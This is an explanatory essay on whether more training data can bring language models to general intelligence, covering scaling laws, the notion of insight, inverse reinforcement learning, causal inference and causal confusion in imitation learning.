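# Training data, sudden insight and the limits of scaling toward general AI

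## The argument and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. AI systems have grown more capable as developers have trained them on more data with more computing power, and many forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume this trend will continue. One argument for a later date is based on what the data contains. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from what people wrote down, and people write down what they did far more often than why they chose to do it. If general intelligence depends on knowing why, more of the same data may never provide that knowledge, and AGI would have to wait until somebody finds another way to provide it.

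### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Training means adjusting the parameters.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers gather an enormous body of web pages, books and computer code. At each position in the text the model assigns its probabilities, and the training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly, so that the token which really came next would have received a higher one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, gives the quantity that pretraining maximises as

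J = average over all texts of Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, P is the probability the model gave it after seeing everything before it, and the sum runs over all positions. Researchers have proposed other objectives, but next-token prediction was still the standard one when *RLP* (2025), a paper with a proposal of its own, reviewed the field.

That formula applies to reasons in the same way as to any other text. If a page explains why a surgeon preferred one operation to another, the model learns to predict the explanation, but if the page lists only the operation and the outcome, it learns to predict just those. Pretraining is in this sense imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's recorded actions. The demonstrators here are all the people whose writing is in the data.

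A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it by the same next-token method on a smaller, curated set of instructions with good responses (supervised fine-tuning). Next, in reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which are scored by a reward. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the technical report on a model named Ring-1T, describes one such sequence. The developers first fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions. They then had it attempt problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers. A last round of reinforcement learning used human feedback to restore safety and general usefulness. The middle stage required checkable answers but no record of how a person would have reasoned.

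Reinforcement learning, however, builds on what the model has already learned. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an extra stage, mid-training, in which developers train the model on data richer in mathematics, science and code, typically 100 to 500 billion tokens. It also reports an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to habits such as checking one's work and backtracking, which only the Qwen models already showed. Two model families are a small sample, but the result suggests that rewards amplify ways of working that the model first picked up from text.

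Some of a model's ability also comes from computation after training. Many current models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better with more computing power for those steps. The parameters don't change during this process, so whatever the model works out is lost when the conversation ends unless a separate system stores it.

### What loss measures, and what ten times the data buys

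Loss is the measure of prediction error that training reduces. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty in the right token gives zero. An average loss of 2 over a large body of text means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens, since e² is about 7.4.

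A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data or computation grows. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/Nᵃ is the penalty for limited model size, and B/Dᵇ is the penalty for limited training data. Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, but by less and less.

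The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure by reading position and colour from the image file, then fitted the formula again. They found the original error margins so narrow that justifying them would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that the errors arose because its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values. Rounding in the published constants had made the errors larger. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. A post on the Shape of Code blog, also titled *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reported errors in how the replication had read the figure. Still, the corrected fit implies that about 20 training tokens per parameter is the best use of a fixed computing budget, which matches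 the two other methods in the 2022 paper, while the old constants implied about 70.

The table shows the corrected formula's results for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It then shows the results for the same model with ten times the data. The last row uses the same tenfold increase in computation for both a larger model and more data.

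| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.081 | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

Ten times the data lowers the loss by 0.043, or about 2 per cent. This is equivalent to the model choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens instead of 7.2. Most of the loss is the floor E, which no amount of training removes, and the extra data removes a little over a quarter of the rest. A further tenfold increase, to 140 trillion tokens, would lower the loss by only another 0.018. With the uncorrected constants, the predicted drop from the first tenfold increase would have been 0.068, so the correction reduced the estimated benefit of more data at this scale.

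These figures are historical and illustrative, since both data sizes lie outside the range of the runs behind the fit and the formula describes one family of models from 2022. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that the advice drawn from it still held. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers now deliberately train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

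Believers in scaling and sceptics agree that nobody can tell from the formula what a model with a loss of 1.931 can do that a model with a loss of 1.974 cannot. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whose 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* is the classic case for scaling, wrote that he did not know which abilities a further fall in loss would bring, and knew of nobody who did. He illustrated the difficulty with a model that always matches "she" to a woman's name, which gains less than 0.02 bits per character over a rival that guesses between "he" and "she". Avoiding mistakes such as calling a person dead ten sentences after calling her alive lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. At roughly four characters to a token, the tenfold increase in data described above lowers the loss by about 0.015 bits per character. That reduction could come from one modest piece of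 grammar, or from more than a hundred rarer abilities of the kind that keeps a story consistent.

### Insight, and three places where it could happen

In psychology, insight is a change in how someone represents a problem that lets them solve it, often suddenly. The standard early example comes from Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. He put fruit outside a cage, too far away to reach with either of two hollow sticks. A chimpanzee named Sultan failed for about an hour. Later, while playing with the sticks, he pushed the thinner one into the end of the thicker one and promptly used the longer stick to pull in the fruit. Köhler thought the change was in how Sultan saw the sticks and the fruit, which had been there all along.

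Later psychologists called this representational change and described several forms of it, including relaxing a false constraint. In the nine-dot puzzle, a person has to join nine dots, laid out in a square, with four straight lines and without lifting the pen. Most people fail because they keep their lines inside the square, though the puzzle doesn't require it. They have to drop this constraint to solve the puzzle, but dropping it doesn't by itself give them the solution.

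Applied to AI, the word can refer to events in three quite different places, and the argument about training data often runs them together.

A model could undergo something like insight during training if its parameters reorganised so that it went from memorising cases to using a general rule. Gwern gives arithmetic as an example. Storing a table of sums takes less of a network's capacity than storing a method of addition, so at first the network uses a table. But no table covers all the sums in a vast body of text, and with enough examples the method may eventually predict better with less capacity and replace the table.

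A model could have an insight **while solving a problem**, with its parameters fixed, by finding a better way to frame the problem. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had this in mind when he asked why the models of early 2025, with nearly all of human knowledge in memory, had not made one new connection that led to a discovery, even though a moderately intelligent person who knew that much surely would have. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) reproduces his question. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), Gwern suggested two causes. The models could not learn from their own experience, and they did no thinking between tasks, whereas people have ideas even in the shower. He sketched a remedy in which a program repeatedly draws random pairs of facts from memory, asks a model for a link between them, has a second model judge the result and stores the few good ones. He guessed that this might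 multiply costs by up to twenty, because nearly all the pairs yield nothing useful.

Finally, the insight could belong to **the researchers who design the models**. Such an insight, or research idea, is a discovery, by people or by AI, that changes how developers build or train AI systems. The 2022 scaling paper contains a modest example. Earlier work had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion, and their model Chinchilla then beat Gopher, a model four times its size, using the same amount of computing power.

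Evidence about one of these places is little help in judging the others. A model whose loss fell smoothly might still solve the nine-dot puzzle by dropping the false rule, and a new idea from its designers could greatly improve a model that never had one itself. So anyone who concludes from the gradual improvement in loss that no breakthrough in AI is coming needs a further argument to get from the first place to the third.

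### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. General intelligence needs to know why actions are chosen, well enough to act well in new situations.
2. Training data mostly records actions and results, and seldom reasons.
3. Fitting those records better does not recover the reasons.
4. More data will not bring the reasons in a sudden jump.
5. No other available method will supply them soon.

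Therefore AGI will come later than current trends suggest.

If premises 1 to 4 are all true, they show only that pretraining on more of the same data will not produce AGI. Any conclusion about dates also requires premise 5, which rules out the other routes, especially reinforcement learning. The capability trends that forecasters extend already include the effects of those other methods. For AGI to arrive "later than trends suggest", the other methods must therefore both fall short of AGI and stop improving capabilities at the pace they have so far.

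The word "why" in premise 1 is ambiguous. It can mean what the person had in mind or what made the action work. A nurse may follow a rule about washing hands with no idea of germs. A system designed to do better than the nurse would need information about germs, but not about what the nurse was thinking. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman play in the game of Go by playing against itself. Its training data included no human games, so it did this without access to any human player's reasons. Most work lacks Go's fixed rules and clear winner, so the example refutes only the version of premise 1 that requires human reasons.

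### Early statements on both sides

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, gave an early version of premise 2 in an essay on insight that he wrote when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. His example was DocSend, a service for sending business documents. Its founders could have interviewed customers and built the ten features they requested most. Instead, they saw that a single problem lay behind the complaints, which was that senders have no control over a document once it has gone out and no idea whether anybody has read it. That idea led to a coherent product, with features that no customer had requested. Newman argued that people reach such ideas after weeks or years of sorting, guessing and discarding, but almost never write that process down, so training data captures the idea without the work behind it. He expected a model to need many worked examples of the process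 to learn it.

Newman included a possible counterexample to his own argument. An acquaintance who was stuck on a calculation in nuclear astrophysics asked GPT-4 whether machine learning could help to find new methods. Its answer was to represent candidate methods as trees of arithmetic operations and search among them with a genetic algorithm, which helped him make progress again. Newman could not decide whether this was a small insight or merely a known technique applied to a related problem. That is hard to settle from one anecdote, especially as the acquaintance had thought to ask about machine learning himself.

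The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different argument against the forecasts in a 2024 essay on what they considered myths about scaling. They pointed out that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word. Users care about emergent abilities, meaning abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones of the same kind, and no law guarantees that these will keep appearing. If models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data, more data will eventually stop helping because it will add no new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that developers could find much more good text. They estimated that transcribing all of YouTube would yield far less than the 15 trillion tokens that Meta had already used for its Llama 3 model. They added that trends can stop without warning, as the growth in computer chips' clock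 speeds did in the 2000s. They put the chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI at virtually zero.

The word "alone" is very important there. Narayanan and Kapoor described progress in AI as a ladder with an unknown number of steps left, and said that researchers on each step had been terrible at predicting when the next would come. That supports premises 3 and 4 but leaves premise 5 open, since the next step could be close. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, goes further and argues that scaling will not solve six problems, including planning at several levels of detail, data efficiency and continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge and skills after the original training). It also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six, which is hard to believe of planning, since models can now finish longer tasks than before.

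Gwern's essay is the main early statement against this argument. He defines the strong scaling hypothesis as the claim that, once researchers have a network design that scales, larger and larger versions will develop more and more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on all the data. His reply to premise 2 is that human writing depends on logic and causality everywhere, even where it never mentions them. A model that has somehow registered what freezers do can more easily continue a sentence about ice cream in a freezer correctly. Early in training, the model picks up letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words go together. As it runs out of such patterns to learn, more and more of its remaining errors are ones that only reasoning can fix. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and attributed the gap of 0.4 or more between models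 and people to everything the models still lacked. On this view premise 3 is false, because fitting the records well enough requires recovering the reasons, or something that does the same job.

Gwern acknowledged that although a perfect predictor would have to understand, training might never get near one. The signal for subtle reasoning might be so faint that learning it would take more text than exists, or the model might keep absorbing facts and never learn the reasoning. The worked example above supports his concern. At Chinchilla's size, each tenfold increase in data reduces the loss by less than half as much as the one before, and the supply of text cannot keep growing tenfold. He thought GPT-3 had answered the doubts, since it learned new tasks from a few examples in its instructions although nobody had designed it to. That was good evidence that prediction can produce more than imitation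 of surface patterns, but weaker evidence that prediction alone can produce general intelligence.

### Which of Newman's claims have dated

Newman gave several reasons why a larger GPT-4 would not produce insights, and most of them described limits of the models at the time. One of these, that the models could not undertake long exploratory work, has plainly dated. In August 2025, in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* on his newsletter, Second Thoughts, he cited a graph on which models could complete software tasks of about two hours. METR, the research organisation behind such measurements, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit.

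Newman had also argued that nobody should expect an insight from a single pass through the network, the computation that yields one token, and that models would first have to learn extended reasoning. He was right that extended reasoning had to come first, but models now write out their reasoning at length, so the objection no longer applies. His claim that models lacked memory is only partly out of date. In 2025 he granted that ChatGPT had a form of memory, but *Continual Learning*, a blog post about an attempt by Hendrycks and colleagues to define AGI by human cognitive skills, reports practically no progress on storing new knowledge for the long term.

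The observation that people rarely record the work behind an idea has held up better because it concerns people rather than any particular model. But developers no longer depend on people to write the missing part. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses a teacher model to add written thoughts to ordinary pretraining text. The model being trained first learns to imitate those thoughts, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to produce thoughts that help it predict the passage that follows. *RLP* also rewards reasoning before prediction, and it works on any text, without checkable answers. Both methods challenge premises 2 and 5, because they generate reasons where the record has none. A generated reason need not be the one the writer had. It only has to make the next passage easier to predict, and a plausible rationalisation may do that nearly as well as the true reason.

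By 2025, Newman had shifted his own case for premise 5 from the parts that models lack to how slowly they learn. By his rough estimate, reinforcement learning yields about one bit of information per attempt, which is whether the attempt succeeded or failed. That is acceptable when an attempt takes minutes, but a model learning to manage a month-long project would get one bit a month. The true rate is better than this, because developers can run thousands of attempts in parallel and reward partial progress. Newman argued that dividing the project into short tasks does not fully solve the problem, because much of what a person learns on one task changes how they approach the whole project, and a separate agent that forgets everything when its task ends passes none of that on. He admitted that he could no longer say exactly what the models were missing. He also wondered whether researchers would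 have any "aha" moments on the way to AGI, or would grind on to the end and then look back for the key insights without finding any.

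## What records of actions can reveal about reasons

Premise 2 is that training data mostly leaves reasons out, and premise 3 is that fitting the data better does not bring them back. Part of this is a mathematical question about what a learner could work out from perfect records of behaviour and unlimited time to study them. The answer depends on whether the learner is looking for what a person was trying to achieve, which is the subject of inverse reinforcement learning, or what made an action work, which is the subject of causal inference.

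### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it. The reward, which here represents the person's goal, assigns a number to each action in each situation.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies every reward under which a given way of behaving is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes all actions equally good. It fits the records perfectly, though nobody would accept it as an explanation. Early methods avoided it by choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, a sensible preference that comes from the researchers rather than the data.

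The problem gets worse once people can make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into actions and contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting actions, p(R). Suppose a doctor can give or withhold an antibiotic, and the patient will recover only with it. If the doctor gives the drug, at least three descriptions fit.

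| Doctor | Reward if patient recovers | Reward if patient stays ill | Way of choosing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring and competent | 1 | 0 | Highest reward | Gives the drug |
| Malicious and always wrong | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward | Gives the drug |
| Indifferent, acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Ignores reward | Gives the drug |

The malicious doctor wants the patient to stay ill and always picks the action that serves this wish worst. Further records of his actions don't help us distinguish him from a caring doctor. If the bacteria become resistant and only a different drug works, the caring doctor switches to it, and so does the malicious one, because it is now the worst way to keep the patient ill. Reversing both the planner p and the reward R leaves the actions unchanged, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) in every situation.

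Scientists usually discard an absurd explanation because it is more complicated than a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would work here, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward. The program for the malicious doctor is the program for the caring doctor with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally simple. The habit explanation, that a person does what the records show and wants nothing, may be simpler than either. It contains little more than the information needed to reproduce the person's behaviour, which any complete explanation must include. An explanation that people would find reasonable also has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, so a rule that favours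 short explanations could favour the wrong one.

The tie between R and −R has a short proof, which fails only if the programming language is rigged, for example by encoding the right answer as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable account is longer. Their arguments for this are informal. One is that people have thought about rationality for a very long time without producing a simple formula.

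Opposite goals can also lead reasonable people to the same action. In their poker example, Alice holds a full house and loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him with a big win, and think, based on his manner, that he has the tens. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. An observer could normally tell which goal she had by watching her in other games, especially when she knew Bob's cards, but only by already assuming that she is more or less rational.

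Asking Alice would help less than it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which an argument changed some people's minds about which choice was rational, and a survey in which the order of the questions changed people's answers about their own values.

All this weakens the case against premise 3 less than it first appears to. The caring and malicious doctors act alike in every possible situation, so a model that confuses them predicts their actions just as well. The confusion matters for a system that has to do better than the people it learned from, because it must know which of their actions were mistakes. If we assume nothing about how rational those people were, then whatever the system does, some goal that fits the records makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

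### What assumptions and varied settings add

One way to address this problem is to assume a degree of rationality. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that a person usually takes the better action but sometimes takes others, with a probability that falls as their value falls. This noise makes it possible to infer how much better one action is than another, whereas perfectly consistent choices would show only which is better. For example, if someone picks A 88 per cent of the time and B 12 per cent, the gap in value at a noise level of 1 is about 2, since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.

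Even then, an action's value mixes what is good about it now with what it leads to. A man who walks through a park every morning may like the park, or the park may just be the quickest way to his office. Cao and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is complete within a single setting. Assign any value v(s) to being in each situation s, and exactly one reward will explain the behaviour:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

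Here f is the reward for action a in situation s, π is the observed probability of that action and λ is the noise level. T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, the sum runs over all s′, and γ is the weight the person gives to the future. With ten situations and four actions in each, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The behaviour fixes 30 of them and leaves 10 free.

A second setting usually removes this freedom. If the man's office moves and he still walks through the park, he probably likes it. Comparing his behaviour in the two settings gives 40 equations for 20 unknown values, and if the actions' effects differ enough between the settings, the solution is unique up to a constant. His choices can't reveal that constant, because adding the same amount to every reward changes none of them. Observing two people with the same reward but different patience can also remove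 the freedom.

This result depends on demanding assumptions: the reward must be the same in both settings, the observer must know the behaviour exactly, and any departure from the best action must be noise of a known kind. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which builds on the result, explains the noise by supposing that the agent tries to vary its actions. Real errors are more systematic. People who put off saving for retirement do it year after year, and under the noise assumption a mistake repeated that often looks like a preference. Observing more than one setting also doesn't expose the malicious doctor, because the assumption of rationality excludes him before anybody looks at the data.

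Still, a large body of text describes similar people acting under different prices, laws and technologies, so it has much of the variety the theorem requires. Text is also full of people's judgements about what others wanted and where they went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree in such judgements, and conclude that they must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. A model might learn those assumptions from the judgements, even though it could not have derived them from the actions. For goals, premise 3 is therefore proven only for a learner that sees nothing but actions and assumes nothing about people.

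### Seeing, doing and imagining

To work out what made an action succeed, a system needs a causal model, a description of what produces what, from which one can compute the effects of an intervention. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, divides causal questions into three levels:

- **Association:** what does seeing X tell an observer about Y?
- **Intervention:** what happens to Y if someone sets X?
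- **Counterfactual:** in a case that has already happened, what would Y have been if X had been different?

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the gap between association and intervention with one of Pearl's examples, a farmer's sprinkler. A farmer who finds the sprinkler running learns something about the season, and therefore about how much it has rained and how slippery the path is likely to be, but learns nothing about the season by turning the sprinkler on. The survey also shows that one can write the same probabilities with the arrows reversed, as if the rain followed from the slippery path, and fit the data just as well. Next-token prediction is likewise a valid way to describe a body of text whether or not the earlier words name causes of the later ones.

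A small example shows how much the levels can differ. Let X be whether a patient takes a drug and Y whether the patient recovers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In system A, a coin toss determines X, and the drug alone determines recovery, so Y = X. In system B, half of the patients have a hidden factor U, such as a mild form of the illness. Only those patients take the drug, and only they recover, so X = U and Y = U, and the drug has no effect.

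| | System A: X causes Y | System B: U sets both |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records with X = 0, Y = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of records with X = 1, Y = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of Y = 1 after seeing X = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of Y = 1 after forcing X = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each record has the same probability under both systems, so a learner that assumes A and a learner that assumes B have the same loss, ln 2 (about 0.69) per record, however many records they see. The records do show that at least half of the patients would recover if everyone were forced to take the drug, because half already take it and recover. But the recovery rate could be anywhere from 1/2 to 1, and the two systems are at opposite ends of that range.

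Experiments also leave some counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose that half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. If each patient in a trial gets only one of the two treatments, the recovery rates are the same in both cases. But a woman who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and not in the second. Questions about a person's reasons are often of this type, because they ask whether she would have chosen differently if some fact had been different.

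*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that these examples are typical. Its causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every causal model, even complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

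The theorem is about data without assumptions. Researchers in medicine and economics regularly draw causal conclusions from observations by adding assumptions, as Wang, Richardson and Robins explain in *Causal Inference* (2025). For example, a researcher who knows that nothing but a coin toss influenced X can rule out system B. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as an engine that takes a question, data and assumptions, and returns whether the data and assumptions together are enough to compute the answer. For premise 3, this means that a lower loss on the same kind of record cannot replace the missing assumption, though a learner might start with one or find it elsewhere in the data.

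### When a better imitator performs worse

The gap between association and intervention has practical effects on imitation learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the road, but its view of the dashboard is masked. The network that sees the light learns to brake when it is on. This predicts the recordings very well, because a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next. It fails on a real road because the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network does not brake when a pedestrian appears. The other network responds to the pedestrian and drives well, even though it has less information.

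They then looked for the same effect in five standard tests: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a simulated one-legged robot hop (Hopper) and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. The imitator also saw the demonstrator's previous action in one condition but not in the other. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

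Imitators without the extra input approached the demonstrator's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. Yet all of them predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. In Pong, the imitator with the extra input had the lower prediction error but earned less reward when it played.

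An earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues shows the same pattern in a near-photorealistic video game. De Haan and colleagues reproduce its figures. The experiment compared a network that was given the car's recent positions with one that wasn't.

| Network | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Corrective interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
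| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The ranges for interventions and collisions overlap, so neither count is strong evidence by itself. But the network without history did better on all three driving measures, even though its predictions were worse. This directly supports premise 3, because the network with the lower loss had learned less about what the actions were for.

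The harm in these experiments came from an extra input variable, not from extra demonstrations. Adding demonstrations improved some of the confused imitators, though there were too few to correct others. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that a model gets worse as its training data grows.

de Haan and colleagues tested whether closer study of the recordings could have revealed the true causes in MountainCar, by measuring how much information each input carried about the demonstrator's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the false one carried 0.654. When they accounted for the previous moment, all three fell below 0.03 bits, so a standard statistical test would have ruled out all of them as causes. The test fails because the car's state follows almost entirely from its state a moment before, so each input adds almost no new information.

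A small amount of interaction did work. The researchers trained a single network to imitate the demonstrator with any subset of the inputs hidden. One way to find the right subset was to let the network play with different inputs hidden and compare the total rewards. On MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. On Pong and UpNDown, it closed the gap to an imitator that had never seen the extra number. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number.

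The other method was to ask the demonstrator what it would do in the situations where the candidate subsets disagreed most. This helped on MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger, an established method in which the expert labels the situations the imitator gets into, needed far more questions for similar rewards, with hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Asking the demonstrator did not help on the Atari games, and the paper suggests that agreement with an expert is an imperfect stand-in for success.

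*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither rewards nor questions to the demonstrator. It varies the state in which each demonstration begins, then hides from the learner any input that shows no sign of influencing the demonstrator. The paper tests the method on two simple control systems. The intervention is milder than the others, but someone still has to change the system's starting state.

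Each of these networks learned one narrow task from scratch, whereas a language model has been trained on text that explains what brake lights are for. The experiments show that a network trained by imitation can rely on the wrong cause even when its loss is very low, but they don't show how often this happens in a model trained on most of what people have written. The remedy also weakens the argument as a whole, because the networks could easily get the information missing from the recordings by acting and having their complete attempts scored, which is how reinforcement learning trains language models. In such cases, premise 3 can hold while premise 5 fails.

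### When the demonstrator saw more than the learner

Information such as the brake light can mislead a learner, but a learner can also lack information that the demonstrator acted on. For example, a doctor may act partly on how a patient looks but record only the test results. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) give the example of drones that film motorway traffic from above. The films show the positions and speeds of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also uses.

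In the simplified version, each variable has two values. Z stands for the positions and speeds that the drone films, and L for the tail light. The driver should accelerate when Z and L have the same value and hold back when they differ. The human driver always gets this right and earns a reward of 1. But L is equally likely to match Z or differ from it, so in the films the driver accelerates half of the time whatever the value of Z. A learner that copies those frequencies exactly is right half of the time and earns an average reward of 0.5. More film would make its estimate of the frequencies more precise but wouldn't raise its reward.

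Copying can still work when the learner lacks some information, and the paper gives the exact condition. If the learner sees everything the expert acted on, copying works. Otherwise, copying can still match the expert's results if the learner observes enough to block every connection between action and reward other than the action's own effects. In the motorway example, the tail light breaks this condition because it influences both what the driver does and whether doing it is a good idea. If it influenced only the driver, who perhaps speeds up out of habit whenever the light is off, the learner could copy the frequencies and do equally well. When the condition fails, the actual numbers in the data sometimes make imitation possible anyway. Pfrommer and colleagues note a practical limit, since the learner must be given the diagram of what influences what.

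This separates the reasons that matter to premise 2 from those that do not. An imitator does no worse without a record of a surgeon's preference between two equally good stitches, but it can do much worse if the record omits the glance in which she saw that the patient was bleeding.

A demonstrator's hidden knowledge causes a further error when a model trained on the records starts to act on its own. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, analysed this error in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). Suppose a demonstrator knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that one. In the records, the opened box always contains the prize, and half of the time it is the left one. A model trained on these records will choose each box with probability 1/2. But once it has chosen the left box, it predicts with probability 1 that the prize is there. It treats its own choice as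 evidence of where the prize is, as the demonstrator's choice was. The correct probability is still 1/2, because the model chose without knowing where the prize was.

Something similar may contribute to confident errors in language models. People who write down an exact date have usually looked it up, so a model that has just guessed one has statistical grounds for continuing as if the date were correct. Ortega and colleagues showed that the error disappears if the model treats its own actions as interventions, updating its beliefs on what happens after it acts but not on the fact that it acted. Ordinary training on records teaches a model to treat its actions as evidence instead. They found that a model can learn to treat them as interventions if its training signal is what the expert would have done in the situation the model has reached. This different kind of data provides much the same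 help that de Haan and colleagues got from their questions in the case of causal confusion.

### Text also contains experiments and explanations

So far the learner has seen only actions and what followed them, but the main reply to premises 2 and 3 is that text contains much more. People write up clinical trials, describe what happened when they changed one line of a program, and explain in textbooks why bridges fall down. In the drug example above, a single sentence could separate system A from system B, which ten billion records of X and Y could not do: "We gave the drug to a hundred patients chosen at random, and 52 recovered." System A predicts that all 100 would recover. Although the number 52 is only the next token in a text for the model, predicting it requires the answer to a question about an intervention.

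Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he says systems cannot do if they learn only associations. The hierarchy theorem supports him when the data are passive observations of the system in question. But language models learn associations between words, and some of those words describe interventions, so the theorem does not show that a language model cannot learn what causes what. Finding out whether trained models have learned it requires experiments on the models themselves.

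A learner can find answers to causal questions in text only where people have run the experiment or understood the mechanism, and many of the most important decisions in business or research happen once, with nothing to compare them to. The learner also has to distinguish reports of trials from reports of correlations, which newspapers often fail to do. People's explanations of their own choices may also be false.

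The classic evidence for this comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). The two psychologists asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their choices, and instead give reasons that would seem plausible to anybody.

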